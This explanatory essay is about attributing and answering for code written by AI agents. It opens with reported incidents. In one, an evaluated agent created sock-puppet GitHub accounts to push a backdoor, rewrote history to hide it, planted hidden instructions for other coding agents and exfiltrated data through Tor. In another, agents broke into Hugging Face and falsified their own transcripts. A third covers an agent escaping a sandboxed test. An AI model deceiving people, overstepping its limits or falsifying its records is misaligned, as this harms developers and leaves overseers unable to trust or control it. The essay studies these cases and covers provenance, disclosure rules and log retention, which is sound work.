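SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned that the pull request to the myNetwork project contained malicious code. The account that had submitted the code argued with him, as did a second account that claimed to belong to a user who had reviewed the change. Demir told Reuters that their replies made him doubt his conclusion, and that he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate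 it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons.

The project had enough evidence to reject the code but very little to identify who had sent it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent had also replaced the branch's history to remove the malicious version, and that the first account thanked the second for its independent check. Anyone who read the thread later would have seen a contributor and a satisfied user, and nothing in git linked the two accounts.

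AISI's transcripts settled the question of who or what was behind the commit. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the pull request. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The Hacker News puts the agent's effort at 34 hours, so the attack had been going on for some time by then.

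Finding out what else had happened took longer. AISI searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with automated tools, had experts read them, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and the tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI told GitHub and worked with it to notify the users the agent had contacted, then published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. If AISI hadn't come forward, the project would probably still know of only two suspicious accounts.

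The transcripts also showed that more than one agent could use the same account. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. GitHub's records could show which account took an action, but identifying the agent using it required the transcripts.

The agent also left hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. If one of those agents had followed them, the resulting commit could have carried an innocent developer's name. An investigator might have traced the instructions to the GitHub account that posted them, but would have needed AISI's records to trace them further.

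### What AISI could not establish

AISI could rule out that anyone had told the agent to deceive people, because it had written the agent's instructions and kept the transcripts. But the instructions may still have contributed to the behaviour. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the instructions in some runs prohibited the intended route because of a configuration error, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also acted this way in some runs with adequate instructions.

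In August, AISI also couldn't say when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's October follow-up treated the incident as an alignment failure, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or respect the limits it had been given (AISI, 2026).

In that follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers placed Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the evaluation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other providers.

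This makes a recorded belief hard to use as evidence. An investigator who finds "these people are simulated" in a trace can't conclude that the agent would have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

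Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They were taking part in a security evaluation and looking for material to help them complete it. According to OpenAI, on 13 July they modified one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and opened a draft pull request there. The change never reached a release. It took another week to establish whose agents they were.

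When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement. Its later timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions, which Hugging Face reconstructed from the agent's logs on an outside machine and compared with its own logs. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the same storage account, as well as the hostname of OpenAI's internal package server. The hostname would probably have shortened the search most, because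 OpenAI could have recognised its own server. If Hugging Face already had the hostname on 17 July and had mentioned it then, OpenAI might have made the connection three days earlier, but OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found it.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, which would make the missed opportunity a day longer. Either way, the two companies were in touch before either knew they were investigating the same incident.

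Exact identifiers were also more useful than general descriptions of the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the companies' first public accounts described materially different entry routes. Someone comparing only those accounts might have thought there were two incidents. But two credentials, a hostname and a storage account are unlikely to all match by chance.

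A single match would have been only a lead, because somebody else could have broken into OpenAI's package server and used it as a relay. The hostname would then have pointed to the wrong party. OpenAI also needed records from its own evaluations to show that its agents had used the credentials. Investigators may never recover some details, since Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions includes only those it could reconstruct, and it deciphered only most of the agent's encrypted material.

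A company that runs agents can also search for such incidents before a victim reports them. In four incidents, Claude went beyond a test that it had been told had no internet access. Anthropic then scanned its transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to estimate how many the search might miss, and Claude's review couldn't catch anything the scan hadn't flagged.

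### What an investigator may conclude

The evidence usually supports a weaker statement than the one people want. For Ada's commit, the possible conclusions range from a name on a commit to a person's intention:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The commit carries Ada's name | The commit itself | Whether she had anything to do with it |
| Someone pushed it with Ada's account | GitHub's push record | Whether Ada, her agent or a thief used the account |
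| It came from Ada's laptop | Login and token records that match the laptop's process records | Who or what was controlling the laptop |
| An agent wrote the exception | A session log with the same edit, confirmed by a record the agent couldn't change | Why the agent wrote it |
| Injected text probably caused it | The text the agent received, prompts without such a request, and repeated runs with and without the text | Who planted the text |
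| The agent probably acted without instructions | The complete input, with no request for the exception in it | What in the model or the task led to it |
| Ada asked for it | A prompt asking for the exception, and evidence that she wrote the prompt | Whether she understood what the code would do |
| Ada intended the harm | Evidence that she knew the effect and wanted it, and good grounds for rejecting the other explanations | Possibly her motive |

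Investigators need not reach these conclusions in order. A company may have a complete session log showing that an agent wrote the code, but no login records to show who started the session. The investigator should state which conclusions the evidence supports and leave the rest open.

In the table, session logs also need confirmation, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records in their own transcripts. If a log shows an edit to `rate_limit.py`, an operating-system record of a write to that file at the same moment would help confirm it.

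Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that how confident investigators can be in a conclusion depends on what they can access. An investigator who sees just a system's outputs can usually report its behaviour only with low confidence.

The people at myNetwork could tell that two accounts had promoted malicious code, but not that one agent controlled both. AISI had the transcripts, so it could identify the agent and rule out that it had been told to deceive. Anthropic had access to the model and, according to Constantin, called the episode "a serious failure of alignment". None of this shows that a person intended the attack, and AISI's account gives no reason to think anyone did.

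To show Ada's intention, the investigator would have to look beyond the repository. A prompt asking for the exception might show that she requested it, but she could have wanted it for a load test and forgotten to remove it. It would be more incriminating if she had sent the header's name to an outsider, or if requests with that header had started arriving from her home.

If the evidence points to the poisoned README instead, the company could report that an agent in Ada's session wrote the exception, probably because of that file. It shouldn't report that the package's maintainer was the attacker. The poisoned version came from the maintainer's account, but somebody may have stolen the credentials for that account too.

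## Who answers for an agent's commit, and which records must be kept?

Suppose the investigator concludes that an agent in Ada's session wrote the exception in `rate_limit.py`, probably because of the poisoned README. The company still has to decide who should repair the code and explain it to customers, and whether anyone did something wrong.

### Causing, authorising and answering for a change

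A person or program causes a change by making it happen. A person authorises a change by allowing it when they have the right to. A person is answerable for a change if others can demand that they explain and repair it.

In Ada's case, the README and the agent together caused the exception. Ada authorised a rate limit. The agent had permission to edit the file, but nobody authorised the exception. Ada is answerable because she committed the code, and the colleague who approved it is answerable too.

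*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes authentication, which establishes which agent is making a request, from authorisation, which depends on whether the agent may take that particular action for that particular task. An agent with a valid token can therefore still exceed what Ada delegated to it. The paper treats prompt injection as a case of the "confused deputy", an old security problem in which a program uses its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. Ada's own authority is limited too, so if her company bans agents from the payment code, her request doesn't authorise an agent to edit it.

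Naming an agent as a commit's author is at most a claim that the agent caused the change. Whoever connected the agent to the repository gave it its permissions, and whoever wrote the prompt gave it its task. The agent also can't be answerable in the ordinary sense, because its session is over, it can't pay for damage, and it can't legally certify that the project may use the code.

### The Linux kernel's rule

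The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding a `Signed-off-by` line. A person adds that line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The person who signs off must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An agent may find a bug, write a fix and commit it, but it must never send anything to the maintainers itself.

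No technical control stops an agent from adding the sign-off line. If the rule works, it is because contributors know that other developers will hold them to their sign-offs.

Until October 2026, contributors also had to disclose AI help in an `Assisted-by` line. By September, the Linux kernel documentation had replaced the model's name with "LLM". In the July discussion of that change, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before applying patches.

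On 8 October, about 30 senior developers at the kernel's yearly Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the requirement, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*. Of the 18,533 changesets in the latest development cycle, 1,884 (about 10%) included the line. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Although his guess was about contributors rather than patches, the true share of AI-assisted patches was surely well above 10%. The current documentation no longer mentions the line.

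Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, had defended it in a July mailing-list thread because he wanted a signal that a patch needed a different kind of review. By October he supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people can learn from a rule what the project expects, even if some of them break it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that by the same logic the kernel should ban compilers, on the grounds that anyone who can't write assembly code doesn't understand the machine. He expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

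Torvalds seems right that a label is a poor test of competence, but it is also a record. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) complains that it will now be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. Nobody could tell reliably before either, because only 10% of changesets were labelled, but an investigator could at least start with those 1,884 changesets.

Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches, and attendees at the summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. The reviewer would see it, but git doesn't store the cover letter, so a later investigator would have to find the email.

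### Fedora, Kubernetes and NetBSD

The Fedora Linux project also allows AI-generated code. Under its policy, "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable" (quoted in Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*). An agent therefore cannot be the author of a contribution, and the commit discloses the agent's help in an `Assisted-by` line.

The Kubernetes project, which develops a system for running software across many servers, doesn't allow that line because it advertises products, according to a post in the Fedora forum thread *Bad example?*. Contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request instead. Fedora's method is better for an audit because every copy of the repository includes the label, while a pull request's description stays on GitHub.

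NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, according to *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). When NetBSD introduced the rule, it presumed such code to be "tainted", meaning that its copyright status was doubtful, and required its core team to approve any exception in writing. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) gives copyright, licensing and low quality as the usual reasons for such restrictions.

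Copyright is a problem for the kernel's rule because contributors certify that they may submit the code, but they usually can't check whether the model reproduced somebody else's. The kernel project leaves that risk with the contributor, while NetBSD tries to avoid it.

LPAR claims that unlabelled AI code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in the United States, because AI output has no copyright there. This seems overstated. People wrote most of the kernel long before language models could write code, and adding some AI-generated files wouldn't remove the copyright in their work. But a record of who wrote what would help in a dispute.

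A ban is no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule. Torvalds argued in January that people who send careless AI code don't label it, and they could ignore a ban just as easily. Content-based detectors are wrong too often to catch them. Still, a ban gives NetBSD's maintainers a simple reason to refuse code when somebody admits or proves that it came from AI.

### Can a reviewer answer for code they barely read?

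All of these projects rely on a person to take responsibility for the code. One objection is that a reviewer who didn't write the code and faces a long queue of agent changes can be responsible for it only in name.

Suppose Ada's colleague has two hours a day for reviews, which is enough for six careful reviews of 20 minutes each. If agents produce 30 changes a day, the colleague can spend only four minutes on each, which is how long they spent on the rate limiter that counted customers by internet address. Their name would be on all 30 approvals, but they probably couldn't explain many of the changes.

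The evidence from actual reviews is patchy but gives the objection some support. The 61.4% figure in *Who Finishes the Job?* covers only pull requests without a recorded review, so it can't show how carefully people read the rest. The kernel developer Sasha Levin submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it. Reviewers and testers missed that the patch slowed the kernel down, according to SoylentNews. Torvalds said the review had been inadequate, partly because nobody had labelled the patch. Levin had put his name to the code, so it was clear who should answer for it, but that didn't prevent the fault.

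A high volume of AI changes isn't always a problem, because a reviewer can understand a two-line fix far more easily than a new 400-line file. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that an update to Linux 7.4 consisted mostly of one- and two-line fixes, and that Torvalds wrote in November 2026 that AI fixes had driven much of it.

Kernel developers also use language models to review patches. Hackaday reports that several models check each patch, to filter out false problems that a single model might report. According to bubbles.town, one of these systems, Sashiko, finds 53.6% of a set of bugs that people later had to fix. All of those bugs had passed human review, so the figure can't show that Sashiko is better than people overall, and it leaves out false alarms. Sashiko might help Ada's colleague find the fault, but they would still be responsible.

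A person can answer for code they didn't write if they can check it independently. Linux Stans describes a bug report about kernel code that was too obscure for Torvalds to follow. He used a language model to help make sense of it, and a test program then confirmed the bug and found three more, so he didn't have to take the model's word for them.

The usual reply to the objection is that responsibility has to rest with someone who can refuse the merge. That is sensible, because a person can always refuse a change, even one they don't understand. At the summit, Torvalds advised maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who know neither the kernel nor their tools.

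But the reply only works if refusing is a real option. If Ada's colleague has to approve 30 changes a day to meet a target, whoever set the target should answer for the missed faults too. The company could limit how many agent changes may wait for one reviewer, so that agents stop when the queue is full.

A company also has to choose carefully whom it names. The owner field in Kainan and Hershman's signed statement holds only a login or an email address, so the company could enter someone who never saw the change and had no power to stop it.

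### Credentials that name both Ada and her agent

When an agent pushes code for a developer, a delegated credential identifies both of them. The developer's own login wouldn't identify the agent, and a shared agent account wouldn't identify the developer.

The IETF's RFC 8693, a standard from 2020 for exchanging access tokens, defines a format for this. A token for Ada's agent could contain these fields:

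```json
{
  "sub": "ada@myorg.com",
  "act": {"sub": "cursor-agent-17"},
  "scope": "orders:push",
  "exp": 1775640000
}
```

`sub` is the person whose authority the agent uses, and `act` is the agent using it. `scope` limits what the token permits, here pushing to the orders repository, and `exp` is when it expires, here 09:20 on 8 April 2026 (UTC). A service that accepts the token can log both names and refuse the push if either party lacks permission. The standard contrasts this with impersonation, the way Ada's Cursor works now, in which the service can't tell the agent from the person.

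If the agent hands the job to a sub-agent, the new token can put the sub-agent in `act` and the first agent in a second `act` inside it. The service must base its decision on the current actor and the token's main fields. The earlier actors are listed only for information.

A delegated credential shows that Ada allowed this agent to push to this repository, but not that she asked for this push. Malicious instructions in a README could still make the agent misuse the access it has, so the credential should have a narrow scope and expire soon. The agent also must not have access to Ada's ordinary token, or it could use that instead. GitHub's audit log records both the user and the agent for actions by Copilot's cloud agent.

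NIST may eventually give companies official guidance on this, as its February concept paper covers agents' identity, authorisation and logs. So far, there are no requirements for companies to meet.

Practice is also behind. The review in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which draws on 89 sources, found few documented deployments that reliably had all three of the properties it looked for: people can trace each important action to whoever delegated it, the action stays within what was delegated, and people can contest it afterwards.

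### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

Most coding agents are probably outside these duties. The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement and the safe operation of critical infrastructure. General programming isn't on the list. Helping to write hiring software doesn't make an agent high-risk. The finished software may be high-risk, though, and its provider then has to document how it was developed.

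Ada's company could still come under the Act if it used an AI model to rate developers from their session logs. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so that model might be high-risk even though the coding agent isn't.

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, and probably afterwards, Ada's company has to base how long it keeps its agents' logs on contracts, other laws and its own needs.

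### How long providers keep records

Default retention periods are mostly short, and even GitHub's audit log goes back only 180 days. OpenAI's compliance log for business customers keeps records for 30 days, according to SenseOn, a security company, and customers can't recover deleted data through OpenAI's compliance interface.

Suppose all of these periods had applied to work done on 8 April 2026:

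| Record | Period | Available until about |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot session data through GitHub's interface | 48 hours | 10 April |
| Claude Code transcript | 30 days by default | 8 May |
| OpenAI compliance log | 30 days | 8 May |
| GitHub audit log | 180 days | 5 October |
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | At least six months | 8 October |
| Git history and pull request | Until someone deletes them | Still available |

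A long retention period doesn't help if the record lacks the relevant content. SenseOn reports that Cursor's audit log, like GitHub's, excludes prompts and replies. It also reports that OpenAI's audit log for API developers covers only administrative events, such as new keys and changed settings.

### A fault found after seven months

The rate limiter in the earlier example counted customers by internet address. Suppose the customer with two shops moves them onto one connection on 8 November instead of 11 May, and Ada's company has relied on the default periods.

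The investigator can still write the test and use `git bisect` to find the squashed commit. The pull request still contains the two original commits, Ada's name and her colleague's approval, given after four minutes. The company's file store still has both versions of the guidelines.

But the session identifier in the first commit's message refers to a log that is gone. The identifier suggests that an agent was involved, but the investigator can't confirm that the agent wrote `request.ip`, or tell whether it received the old guidelines or ignored the new ones. GitHub's audit log no longer contains the push or the merge either.

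The company can therefore still tell who answers for the change, but not what went wrong. Ada and her colleague could take the blame for an outdated file that neither of them knew about.

Even a much longer fixed period would miss some faults. The three extra bugs found in Torvalds's tests had been in the kernel since 2013. Liu's study of AI-written commits showed that faults in agent-written code can also persist.

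A small record is worth keeping for as long as the code is in use. It would contain the commit and session identifiers, the model version, the owner, the approvals, and hashes of what the agent read and wrote. This takes little storage. At 512 bytes per event, about what *Agent Flight Recorder* used, Elastic's 13 million events from two months would take 6.7 GB, or roughly 40 GB a year.

Full prompts and tool results take more space and expose more private information, so they should be kept only for a limited time. The company can set that limit by measuring how long past faults went unnoticed and choosing a period that would have covered, say, 95% of them. It should also be able to suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a fault, so that the log doesn't expire during the investigation.
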